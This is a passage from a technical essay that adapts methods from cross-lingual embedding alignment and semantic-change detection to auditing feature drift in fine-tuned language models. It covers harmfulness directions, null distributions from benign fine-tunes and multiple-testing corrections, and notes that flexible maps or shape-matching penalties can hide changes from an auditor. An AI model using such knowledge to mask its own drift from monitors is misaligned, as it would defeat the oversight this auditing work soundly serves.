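Suppose that in one language "dog" is a neighbour of both "cat" and "wolf", but "cat" and "wolf" are not neighbours. In the other language, all three are neighbours of each other. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0 for the first graph and 3, 3 and 0 for the second. In each graph, it takes the two largest eigenvalues to pass 90 per cent of the total, so $\Delta = (3-3)^2 + (1-3)^2 = 4$. A $\Delta$ of zero would not prove that the graphs match, because graphs with different links can have the same eigenvalues. The graph also leaves out how close two neighbours are. And the eigenvalues don't depend on which word is at which node, so swapping "cat" and "wolf" in one language would not change $\Delta$.

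Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measure the worst case. Their Gromov-Hausdorff distance is, for centred spaces,

$$d_{GH} = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \max\Big\{\max_x \min_y \lVert Qx - y\rVert,\ \max_y \min_x \lVert Qx - y\rVert\Big\}.$$

The measure is the largest distance between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other space, after one space has been rotated to make that distance as small as possible. It cannot be computed exactly for a real vocabulary, so the approximation uses the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. A worst-case measure has some appeal for safety work, because the one feature that moved may be the dangerous one. However, a single stray word can determine the result, and the nearest neighbour may not be the correct translation. The approximation also leaves out rare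 words, which are the most likely to be out of place.

Relational similarity is the only one of the three measures that needs anchor pairs. Given a list of translation pairs, one computes the cosine between every two source words, does the same for their translations, and correlates the two sets of cosines. This comes closest to the condition in the theorem, but a correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. If three cosines are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one space and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the other, the correlation is 1, yet no rotation can match the spaces, because rotations leave cosines unchanged. An auditor who uses this measure should also look at the differences between corresponding cosines.

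How well do such measures predict whether a map will work? Over eight language pairs, Søgaard and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.89 between $\Delta$ and translation accuracy. On about ten pairs, Patra and colleagues found 0.87 for their own measure and 0.61 for $\Delta$. These figures did not hold up on a larger sample. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, collected results for 556 language pairs, and the correlations for both measures lay between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the dictionary and the mapping method. They did better with a simpler quantity,

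$$\mathrm{SVG} = \sum_{i} (\log \sigma_{1i} - \log \sigma_{2i})^2,$$

where $\sigma_{1i}$ and $\sigma_{2i}$ are the sorted singular values of the two embeddings, which describe how far the vectors spread along each main axis. Its correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. It also ignores which word is where.

All these studies compare different languages, whereas an auditor compares versions of one model. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) came closer to this in *IsoVec*, where they trained 25 slightly different embeddings for each of Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil and mapped each one onto English. Within a language, the measures were nearly useless. Higher relational similarity should go with better translation, but the correlation was −0.03 for Bengali and −0.54 for both Ukrainian and Tamil. Accuracy differed little between versions, and the researchers suspect that the measures are too coarse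 to detect such small differences. So a measure that separates Spanish from Finnish may not rank two neighbouring checkpoints correctly.

### Failures of the map and failures of the search

Conneau and colleagues developed an adversarial method that looks for a rotation without any anchors. Søgaard and colleagues tested it on languages the original work had not covered, and also ran a version that used identically spelled words as anchors. Precision here is the percentage of test words whose nearest neighbour after mapping is a correct translation.

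| Language pair | Precision without anchors | Precision with identical words as anchors | Eigenvalue difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
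| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

Finnish has more than ten grammatical cases, so a Finnish noun has many forms where an English one has two. The researchers suspected that this kind of difference caused the alignment to fail. They ruled out a lack of Finnish text by training on a corpus of 1.7 billion words, which still gave a precision of zero. Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, aligned with each other passably.

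They then kept the languages fixed and varied the training. Spanish and English embeddings aligned well when both were trained on the same kind of text, whether parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical documents, but precision was close to zero when the two kinds differed. Changing the context window on the Spanish side from 2 words to 10 lowered precision by less than a point. But when they trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm, one that predicts a word from its context instead of the context from the word, precision fell from 81.89 per cent to 0.00. The new Spanish vectors did about as well as the old ones on tests of word similarity within Spanish, so poor quality does not explain the drop.

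The drop from 82 to zero probably occurred because the method failed to find a map that existed, rather than because the two spaces have nothing in common. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, avoided differences between languages by using only English. They trained embeddings with five algorithms on two separate samples of Wikipedia. The adversarial method matched more than 99 per cent of the test words when both embeddings came from the same algorithm, but none when the algorithms differed, even if both had been trained on the same sample. Yet orthogonal Procrustes with 5,000 anchor pairs matched between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent in every combination, so a good rotation existed each time. Normalising and centring the vectors first made no difference to the adversarial method, and Hartmann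 and colleagues concluded that its search gets stuck in poor solutions.

Three language pairs in the table have a precision near zero without anchors, but all three reach between 28 and 43 per cent with anchors as crude as shared spellings. Even without anchors, about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as Turkish. Both results suggest that the search is unreliable. The correlation of 0.89 is for the column without anchors. It drops to 0.69 for the column with anchors, so part of what $\Delta$ predicts is whether the search succeeds.

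An auditor with thousands of anchor pairs can disregard search failures, but not the Finnish result, where only 28 per cent of words were matched correctly even with anchors available. Near-perfect matching of English with English can also leave what she would count as drift, because a word counts as matched if its partner is the nearest word, even if the two are some distance apart.

### Undertrained embeddings or different languages

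Languages that differ greatly from English often have small Wikipedias too, so comparing languages mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the amount of data. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tried to separate these effects in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* They found that mapping from English tends to be more accurate when the other language has a larger Wikipedia (correlation 0.72). They then simulated data shortages by training Spanish, Arabic and Japanese embeddings on fractions of the available text, or by stopping the training early.

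Their most informative experiment again mapped English onto English, using a fully trained embedding and a snapshot from partway through training. Even with anchor pairs and the same algorithm on both sides, frequent words reached a perfect score only after 0.4 billion updates (one for each word of running text), and infrequent words after 0.6 billion. When corpus size varied instead, frequent words needed a million sentences and infrequent words five million, which is more than most small languages have on Wikipedia. The lag was larger between English and Spanish. Accuracy on frequent words levelled off at one to two million sentences, while rarer words kept improving up to about ten million. Rare words may lag because each occurrence of a word adjusts its vector, and they have few occurrences.

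The shape of the embedding space also takes longer to settle than performance does. Relational similarity between Spanish and English kept rising after translation accuracy and training loss had flattened out. Vulić and colleagues speculate that randomness in training slowly pushes the weights towards more generic solutions, which are more likely to resemble each other. If language models behave the same way, two late checkpoints with equal loss and benchmark scores could still differ in geometry, and an auditor might mistake this difference for a change in what the model represents.

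Patra and colleagues attribute the problem to differences between the languages. They measured a Gromov-Hausdorff distance from English of 0.17 for French, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean, and concluded that the assumption holds less well for more distantly related languages. They did not equalise the amount of text, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. Vulić and colleagues did equalise it, and used languages from the same regions as Spanish so that the Wikipedias would cover similar topics. The hardest case was Basque, which is unrelated to Spanish. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 means that the correct translation always comes first, and a translation that always came second would score 0.5.

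| Training text | Spanish to English score | Basque to English score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Same amount of text | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same amount, similar topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Same amount, similar topics, word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The researchers emphasise that the gap between Spanish and Basque shrinks from 0.291 to 0.129, but equal text and similar topics account for only a sixth of the original gap. Most of the reduction comes from removing word endings, which lowers the Spanish score by 0.130 and the Basque score by 0.016. No step raised Basque above its starting score. Quechua's gap of 0.506 disappears once both languages have the same amount of text, but that amount is so small that the Spanish score falls to 0.037, leaving nothing to compare. Galician, a close relative of Spanish, supports the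 researchers' case because its small gap of 0.068 nearly disappears with equal text.

The English experiment shows that short training is enough to make two spaces hard to align, even when nothing else differs. But training may not explain most of the failures between distant languages, and for Basque it apparently doesn't.

### Normalising, bending and local maps

One remedy is to adjust the vectors before fitting the map. A rotation preserves length, so it can't exactly match two vectors of different lengths, or two spaces whose means have different lengths. Scaling every vector to length one fixes the lengths but shifts the mean, and subtracting the mean changes the lengths again. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore alternates the two steps until every vector has length one and the mean is zero, which takes about five rounds. This raised Procrustes accuracy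 for English–Japanese from 1.7 to 44.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent after a single round of centring and scaling. For English–Spanish, accuracy rose only from 81.4 to 81.5 per cent.

Vulić and colleagues found that a single pass of scaling, centring and scaling again was practically as good as the full procedure. But the preprocessing comparisons they report in detail are for Spanish, where Zhang and colleagues had almost nothing to gain either, so a single pass may not be enough for harder pairs.

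If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, for example because some trait had become stronger in all contexts, centring each model by its own mean would remove the change completely. Within a lineage, where the coordinates are comparable from the start, an auditor should therefore record the difference between the two means before centring.

Another remedy is to fit several local maps instead of one map for the whole space. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) fitted separate linear maps from English to German in seven neighbourhoods, each containing the words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to a chosen word. The map fitted near "multivitamins" put the correct translation in its top ten for 68.2 per cent of test words from that neighbourhood, 67.3 per cent near "antibiotic", and only 14.7 per cent near "dinosaur".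 On the "dinosaur" test words, a map fitted in that neighbourhood reached 77.1 per cent, and a single global map fitted on all the neighbourhoods reached 63.2 per cent. Nakashole and Flauger infer that the true mapping between the spaces is non-linear but approximately linear within small neighbourhoods.

The poor result for dinosaurs is weaker evidence against a single linear map than it looks, because a fit on vitamins might not find such a map even if it were exactly right. Better evidence is that the local maps beat the global one in all seven German neighbourhoods. The pattern was less clear for English–Swedish, where the global map was slightly ahead in three of seven neighbourhoods and the largest advantage for a local map was among surnames, at 57.1 per cent against 24.3. Either way, an auditor who wants to move a harmfulness direction should test the map on prompts similar to the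 ones she will monitor.

Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, give a condition for when a single linear map is exactly right. They prove that the true map is linear, apart from a constant offset, if and only if it preserves analogies. If "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" in one language, the same must hold for the translations. One direction is immediate, since a linear map $M$ turns equal differences into equal differences. For the other, centre the spaces so that $M(0) = 0$, and apply the condition to the trivial analogy

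$$(x + y) - y = x - 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M(x+y) - M(y) = M(x).$$

So the map preserves addition, and therefore multiplication by fractions. The researchers extend this to all real numbers. The proof assumes that the space contains points such as $x + y$, but a real vocabulary is finite and its analogies hold only approximately. Still, in experiments with twelve languages, linear maps fit better where the embeddings encoded analogies well.

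The result suggests a check for language models that doesn't require fitting a map between them. An auditor could take pairs of requests that differ only in being harmful or harmless, across several topics, and compare the difference vectors within each model. If the vectors for chemistry and computer security are the same in the base model but not in the fine-tune, no linear map can carry one space exactly onto the other. Passing the check wouldn't guarantee that a rotation works, because a linear map may also stretch the space.

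Non-linear maps can improve on linear ones. *LNMap* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) trains an autoencoder for each language, a network that encodes each vector and rebuilds it, and then learns small neural networks that translate one language's codes into the other's and back. With 1,000 anchor pairs, it beat a strong supervised method by about 18 percentage points on average for languages with little text. For languages with plenty of text, linear autoencoders did better than non-linear ones. In *Non-Linear Instance-Based Cross-Lingual Mapping for Non-Isomorphic Embedding Spaces*, Glavaš and Vulić (2020) first find the best rotation. Their method then moves each point by its own vector, estimated from the shifts of its nearest neighbours among the anchors, and repeats the procedure. They report gains over four other methods across 28 language pairs, especially for distant languages. *A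 survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) likewise concludes that distant pairs benefit most from work on better maps.

A map that removes more of the mismatch is better for translation, but in feature tracking it can remove the change the auditor is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the activations of all harmful prompts by a vector $v$ and left everything else in place. A rotation fitted on a broad sample of text can't remove much of this shift, so most of $v$ remains as a measurable difference. If some of the anchors are harmful prompts, the second step of Glavaš and Vulić's method estimates $v$ from them and corrects for it, which makes the two models appear to agree. Flexible maps are useful for moving a probe to a new model, but a more constrained map is better for measuring change.

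### Training the spaces to match

The remedies so far try to align two embeddings that have already been trained. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the mismatch would still arise if the embeddings were trained together. Using parallel text, meaning documents with their translations, they jointly trained each word's vector to predict both the word's own context and the context of its counterpart in the other language. For comparison, they also trained embeddings for the two languages separately on the same documents and mapped them afterwards.

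For Finnish and English, $\Delta$ was 28.9 with joint training and 115.9 with separate training. (These values are much larger than those in Søgaard and colleagues' table because the graphs had 10,000 words instead of ten.) Precision was 65.2 per cent with joint training and 26.3 per cent with mapping. The difference was small for German, at 70.6 against 65.3 per cent. The Finnish corpus was the smallest of the four, with 55 million words on its English side against about 500 million for German. So neither the Finnish language nor the small corpus makes a shared space impossible.

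The comparison is uneven because joint training used word-by-word alignments between the documents, whereas the mapping method had no anchors. A failed search could explain part of the mapping method's poor Finnish result. Ormazabal and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches need different amounts of supervision. *Beyond Offline Mapping* (2020) reduces the need for parallel text by holding translated context vectors fixed and learning the other language's embedding around them.

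Marchisio and colleagues made similarity of shape part of the training objective. They first train an English embedding and freeze it. Then they train the other language's embedding to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting context words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}$ penalises a difference in shape from English. In one version, the penalty is the distance left between known translations after the best rotation, and training starts from the English vectors of those translations. In another version, which needs no dictionary, they list the cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words of each language, sort both lists and penalise a low correlation between them.

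With matched data, the shape penalty raised precision modestly, from 15.2 to 16.9 per cent for Bengali, from 14.4 to 17.1 for Ukrainian, and from 11.6 to 11.8 for Tamil. It helped more when the English vectors came from a different program and from web pages instead of news. In that setting, ordinary training without a dictionary gave a precision of zero for all three languages. The shape penalty raised this to 13.5 per cent for Bengali, 13.1 for Ukrainian and 6.8 for Tamil.

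A developer could add a similar penalty when fine-tuning a language model so that old probes keep working, but no one else could. The penalty might also hide changes as well as prevent them. In the experiments by Marchisio and colleagues, the version with the highest relational similarity did not give the best translations in any of the three languages. A fine-tune trained to resemble its base by some measure will score well on that measure, so the score is then weak evidence that a particular direction has kept its meaning.

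### Counterparts in language models

Word embeddings give each word one vector, whereas a language model computes a new activation in every context, which may make alignment easier. *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (2021) uses BERT, an early transformer language model, to obtain word vectors from parallel text. Relational similarity between languages was substantially higher than for ordinary word embeddings, and translation was about ten percentage points more accurate. The paper attributes this to taking matching words from matching contexts. An auditor can match contexts even more closely, word for word, by running identical prompts through two models.

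Most causes of alignment failure should be weaker between models in the same lineage, because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's geometry and doesn't have to arrive at it independently. Early checkpoints and rare features benefit less from this. If directions in a language model stabilize the way word vectors do, those that few training texts activate will stabilize last, and a map that fits common features could still misplace them. Many safety-relevant features are probably rare, since most training text has nothing to do with building weapons or deceiving an overseer.

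| Cause of failure in word embeddings | Plausible counterpart in language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small corpus or short training | Early pretraining checkpoints | Inference. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares such checkpoints, but through a shared dictionary and not a fitted map |
| Shape still changing after scores level off | Late checkpoints with equal loss and benchmark scores | Inference |
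| Different kinds of text | Changed data, such as fine-tuning on a specialised dataset | Tested in part: Tsatsos applies a base model's harmfulness probe to its fine-tunes. Inference for models pretrained on different text |
| Different embedding algorithm | Different architecture | Tested for truthfulness and sentiment: Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models |
| Different languages and word forms | Different tokenisers | Tested in part: Sadeghi and Becker avoid the mismatch by comparing only the last token of each text |
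| Rare words align last | Rare features, including latents that seldom fire | Inference for fitted maps |
| Best map varies across the space | A map fitted on neutral text and applied to harmful prompts | Tested in part: Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on neutral sentences, then moved truthfulness and sentiment directions. Inference for harmfulness |
| Search without anchors fails | None when both models can process the same text | Tested: Sadeghi and Becker obtained their anchor pairs this way |

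## Separating real change from alignment noise

Linguists who study how word meanings change align the embeddings from two periods and count a word as changed if it still doesn't line up. Early studies recovered many real changes this way, but later work showed that the same procedure finds change even in text where none could have happened. An auditor can use the controls from that later work to judge how large a drift score must be to indicate real change.

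### Change as whatever fails to align

Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, trained a separate embedding on books from each five-year period between 1900 and 2005. They assumed that most words had kept their meaning, so that a word the map failed to align had possibly changed. For each word $w$ they fitted a linear map $W_t$ from the later space to the first one, using only the word's nearest neighbours. The change score is the cosine distance that remains after the mapping,

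$$d_t(w) = 1 - \cos(W_t w_t,\ w_0),$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The score for "tape" began to rise in the 1950s, when magnetic tape recorders came into use. To date the change, Kulkarni and colleagues standardised each period's scores across the whole vocabulary to account for general drift in the language. They then compared the word's average score before and after each date. They also shuffled the order of the periods, typically 1,000 times, to see how often chance alone produced as large a jump. This method dated the change in "tape" to 1970, with a p-value below 0.0001.

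Hamilton and colleagues replaced the local maps with a single orthogonal Procrustes map between consecutive decades, fitted on the whole vocabulary, and used the same cosine distance. One of their examples is "broadcast", which shifted from scattering seed to transmitting signals. They ranked all reasonably frequent words by how far they had moved between the 1900s and the 1990s, and checked the top ten by hand. Seven of the top ten from word2vec vectors had really changed, compared with four of the top ten from a matrix factorisation of word counts. The false ones included "cover" and "special", which had moved because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers. An auditor can avoid this kind of error by running identical prompts through both models.

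### How one changed word moves the others

The "podcast" example showed that a wrong pairing distorts a Procrustes map. A correct pairing does the same if the word itself has changed. Suppose that "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "wolf" at (0.6, 0.8) in both an early and a late embedding. The coordinates already agree, so the right map is the identity. "Mouse" starts at (0.8, −0.6) and, having become a computer device, ends at (−0.6, −0.8), a turn of 90 degrees. With all four words as anchors,

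$$YX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.52 & 1.32 \\ 0.32 & 1.48 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{0.32 - 1.32}{1.52 + 1.48} = -\frac{1}{3}.$$

The fitted map is a clockwise rotation of 18.4 degrees. "Cat", "dog" and "wolf" each have a change score of 0.05 although they haven't moved, and the score for "mouse" is 0.68 instead of 1. If the vectors for "mouse" were twice as long, the rotation would be 53 degrees, which is another reason to normalise before fitting.

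More anchors dilute the effect, but more dimensions bring some of it back. Take $N$ anchors of length one, spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and let one of them turn by 90 degrees. In the plane of its old and new directions, the other anchors add about $N/d$ to each diagonal entry of $YX^\top$, and the one that moved adds 1 off the diagonal. Therefore

$$\tan\theta = \frac{d}{2N}.$$

Even with 10,000 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, the alignment map tilts by 11.6 degrees within the plane containing the changed feature's old and new directions. Most features lie almost entirely outside this plane and barely seem to move. Features that resemble the changed feature's old or new direction appear to drift along with it, which an auditor could mistake for a change in a whole family of related features.

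*Fake it Till You Make it* (Gruppi, Adalı and Chen, 2021) gives a real example from English texts of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. "Bit" gained the sense of a binary digit, while "bag" kept its meaning. When every shared word served as an anchor, the change score was 0.40 for "bit" and 0.41 for "bag". With anchors chosen for stability, it was 0.61 for "bit" and 0.01 for "bag".

Kulkarni and colleagues' local maps, like any flexible map, can also hide change. If a word and all its neighbours have shifted in the same way, the map fits that shift and the word's score stays low.

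### Choosing anchors that have not changed

To keep changed words out of the fit, one has to know which words they are, and finding them is the purpose of the fit. Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, solve both problems together. They assume that each anchor pair $(x, y)$ is either good, in which case $y$ lies close to $Qx$, or noise, in which case $y$ is a random draw from a broad cloud that has nothing to do with $x$:

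$$y \sim \begin{cases} N(Qx,\ \sigma^2 I) & \text{good pair} \\ N(\mu,\ \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I) & \text{noise.} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm first fits a rotation to all pairs using ordinary Procrustes. It then labels each pair good or bad, whichever is more probable, and refits the rotation on the good pairs. It repeats these two steps until the share of good pairs stabilizes.

The algorithm labelled 45.5 per cent of the anchor pairs as noise in the embeddings that Hamilton and colleagues had used for the 1900s and 1990s, including all ten of the words that had moved furthest. The new map also corrected some obvious errors made by ordinary Procrustes, which had placed the modern "car" closest to the old "cab" and the modern "driver" closest to the old "stepped". The new map placed each of these modern words closest to its own older embedding.

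Nearly half the vocabulary can't have changed its meaning in ninety years. After Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues removed infrequent words, only 121 noisy ones remained, so most of the rejected pairs were probably rare words with unreliable vectors. The share of rejected pairs also varies widely with the data. When Gruppi and colleagues ran the algorithm on British and American English, it rejected about 5 per cent of the 26,064 shared words, but only 3 per cent of the words on their list of known differences in meaning. The algorithm is useful for cleaning anchors, but a pair it accepts may still have changed.

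Gruppi and colleagues create their own examples of change by picking random words and pushing each one's vector towards that of another word, $v_w \leftarrow v_w + r\,v_t$. They then train a small classifier to distinguish these from words they presume stable. The words that the classifier labels stable become the new anchors, and the cycle repeats. On a standard benchmark in four languages, with 31 to 48 test words each, this method got one more word right per language than using every word as an anchor. Choosing anchors carefully can evidently correct the result for a word like "bag" without improving average accuracy by much.

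*AETAS* (2025), a study of legal history, uses a simpler method. It aligns the embeddings using all words, then aligns them again using only the 1,000 words that moved least. The rankings of changed words from the two alignments had a correlation of 0.83. Because the first alignment determines which words anchor the second, the study treats the second only as a robustness check.

### Why rare words seem to change

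Even a perfect map would leave another error. Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent estimates of the vector of an unchanged word, both of length one and drawn from the same distribution. Then

$$E\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2\,d(x,y),$$

so the expected change score is

$$E[d(x,y)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i).$$

*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) proves that an unchanged word has a positive expected change score, equal to the sampling variance of its vector. A rare word appears in few contexts, so its vector usually has a larger variance and the word appears to have changed more.

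Dubossarsky and colleagues measured the size of this effect by shuffling a century of English fiction, so that each artificial decade contained text from all ten real ones. Word meanings can't change between such decades, yet the change scores remained clearly above zero, though lower than in the real corpus. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed a law of conformity, by which frequent words change more slowly. The law may be partly true, but most of the evidence for it was an artefact, because the correlation between frequency and change score was almost the same in the shuffled corpus (−0.747) as in the real one (−0.748). In a regression, frequency explained 67 per cent of the variation in real change scores and 56 per cent in shuffled ones.

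A harmfulness direction computed from few prompts can seem to differ between two models even when it hasn't changed. The variance of a mean is roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so if the expected change score of an unchanged direction is 0.20 with 50 prompts in each group, it is about 0.02 with 500. Using the same prompts for both models cancels part of this error, because the errors in the two estimates are then similar. Linguists who compare word embeddings across decades can't do this, because each decade has different texts.

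### One space for all periods

Temporal referencing avoids alignment. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) pool the text from all periods and replace each occurrence of a word under study with a time-stamped version, such as "computer" labeled 1920 or 1970. A word stays unstamped when it serves as context for another word. A single training run then gives every stamped word its own vector in a common space, so the vectors are directly comparable. The method assumes that the context words have mostly kept their meaning.

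The researchers compared temporal referencing with the usual method, which trains embeddings separately and then aligns them. For each method, they subtracted the average change score on shuffled text from the average on real text. The difference was 0.059 with temporal referencing and 0.033 with the usual method, a gain of 0.026. Part of this gain could come from the context vectors, which are trained on all the text at once. The researchers therefore repeated the test with word-count vectors, which have one axis per context word and so need no alignment. The gain fell to 0.005, so most of the original gain seems to come from avoiding alignment.

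An auditor usually can't retrain finished checkpoints together, but she can train one dictionary on the activations of several, as a crosscoder does.

### Planting known changes

A shuffled corpus shows how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how much real change it misses. To measure that, researchers introduce changes of known size. Kulkarni and colleagues made 20 copies of a Wikipedia sample and, in the last ten, replaced some occurrences of one word with another. This gave the second word a new meaning but also made it more frequent, and a detector might respond only to the increase in frequency.

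*Time-Out* uses sense injection, which controls for changes in word frequency. Dubossarsky and colleagues divided modern American text at random into seven artificial periods. They then took sentences containing a donor word, replaced it with a recipient word, and added these sentences to the later periods in steps of 25 per cent. "Shoulders", for instance, gradually acquired the contexts of "horde". For each of 356 recipients, they also raised the frequency of a control word at the same rate, but only by adding sentences that originally contained it. A word counted as changed if its largest jump between neighbouring periods fell on one of the four steps with injections, and as stable if it fell on one of the two without.

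| Type of word | Correct by guessing a step at random | Correct with aligned embeddings | Correct with temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (control) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Changed, new sense unrelated to the old | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Changed, new sense related to the old | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Aligned embeddings identified stable words barely better than chance. Temporal referencing helped mostly by reducing false alarms, but it still classified 43 per cent of the stable words as changed. It did not improve detection of new senses that resemble the old one. These may be the harder cases for an auditor too, if a dangerous feature develops from a related harmless one.

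### A null distribution for language models

The case for applying these controls to language models rests mostly on inference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests models by their answers, first sampling the same model twice to confirm that the measured difference is zero. None of the methods based on internal activations that Kaplan reviews includes such a null test.

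In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran a null test of an internal method by training a crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. A latent that belongs equally to both models should have a relative decoder strength of 0.5, and the latents designed to pick up differences all lay between 0.492 and 0.506. So the method didn't produce false differences between identical models. This is an easier test than a shuffled corpus, though, because identical copies have no training variation between them.

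A set of harmless fine-tunes would be a closer counterpart to the shuffled corpus. The auditor trains several copies of the suspect model's base model on benign data, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the suspect but a different random seed for each copy. She computes the drift of every feature in every copy, and these scores form the null distribution. Suppose the harmfulness direction has turned by 25 degrees in the suspect model, a drift score of 0.09, while its scores in 19 benign copies range from 0.02 to 0.07. If the suspect were just another benign run, it would have a 5 per cent chance of scoring highest of the 20.

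The meaning of a positive result depends on the choice of null. Measuring one model twice with different prompts captures only sampling error. Repeating the suspect model's training with a new seed shows whether the drift is reproducible, but harmful data would produce the same drift again. Only the benign runs show whether the drift exceeds what ordinary training causes, which can be large. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in matched runs, benign drift reached 72 and 65 per cent of dangerous drift in two of the models. If the auditor trains a new sparse autoencoder for each copy, differences between dictionary seeds add further noise.

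Total drift is a poor test statistic. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that training on a benign task moved a model's activations further than training that restored harmful capabilities. Each feature therefore needs its own null distribution, and a suspect model may still be dangerous even if every tracked feature stays within its null distribution.

An outside auditor can run this design on an open-weight base model, but she has to guess the developer's training recipe. For checkpoints along a pretraining run, repeating the training may be too expensive even for the developer. A cheaper way to build a null is to branch several short runs off one checkpoint, each with the same mix of data in a different order.

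The auditor can also use the benign copies to choose anchors. She can pick texts whose activations keep their relative positions across all the benign runs, then fit the map to the suspect model on those texts. This avoids the circularity in *AETAS* because the suspect model isn't used to select the anchors. Some anchors may still have moved in the suspect model, so she should check that the result holds when she leaves out different subsets of them.

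Planted changes calibrate the procedure. The easiest method, which follows Gruppi and colleagues, adds a known vector to the recorded activations of some prompts and finds the smallest shift that the procedure detects in, say, 80 per cent of trials. This tests the map and the score, but real training rarely produces such a clean shift. Kaplan instead took two open models and trained copies of each on sets of medical answers, with the proportion of subtly harmful answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent across the sets. The model trained only on correct advice corresponds to the control words in sense injection, since it went through the same kind of training without the harmful content.

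That experiment also shows why it is better to calibrate against the amount of harmful data than against the model's answers. Internal readings shifted steadily with the harmful share in both models. But the model that reasons before answering gave answers like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With its reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily too. An auditor who had calibrated against its default answers would have dismissed correct internal readings as false alarms.

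### Testing thousands of features at once

A 5 per cent significance threshold is tolerable when testing one direction chosen in advance. But if we test all 32,768 latents in a dictionary and none has really changed, we should still expect about 1,638 false alarms on average (32,768 × 0.05).

| Tests | False alarms at a threshold of 0.05 | False alarms at a threshold of 0.001 | Chance of at least one false alarm at 0.05, if tests are independent |
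|---|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 50 directions | 2.5 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 50 directions at 40 checkpoints | 100 | 2 | nearly 100% |
| 32,768 latents | 1,638 | 33 | nearly 100% |

If 20 latents had really changed and the test caught them all, they would make up about 1 per cent of the latents over the 0.05 threshold.

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, dealt with this problem for words. They used BERT, which gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, and shuffled the period labels among the occurrences to see how often chance produced as large a distance. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

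$$P_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted results should be false. On a forum for Liverpool football supporters, the word "shovel" had a p-value of 0.021, which rose to 0.061 after correction for 97 tests and was no longer significant. In a simulation with about 31,000 words and 500 planted changes, seven of the ten top-ranked words were real changes without the correction, and nearly all ten were with it.

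The correction can't fix a null distribution that omits a source of variation. Human annotators judged that 40 of the 97 forum words had not changed, but five of these were among the 30 words that remained significant after correction. That makes 17 per cent of the significant words false positives, against a target of 5 per cent. The numbers are small, but shuffling the labels accounts only for chance in which occurrences fall into which period, not for words that refer to new events without changing their meaning. Liu and colleagues also point out that the procedure assumes independent tests, while word usage is correlated. Latents that fire on similar text are correlated too.

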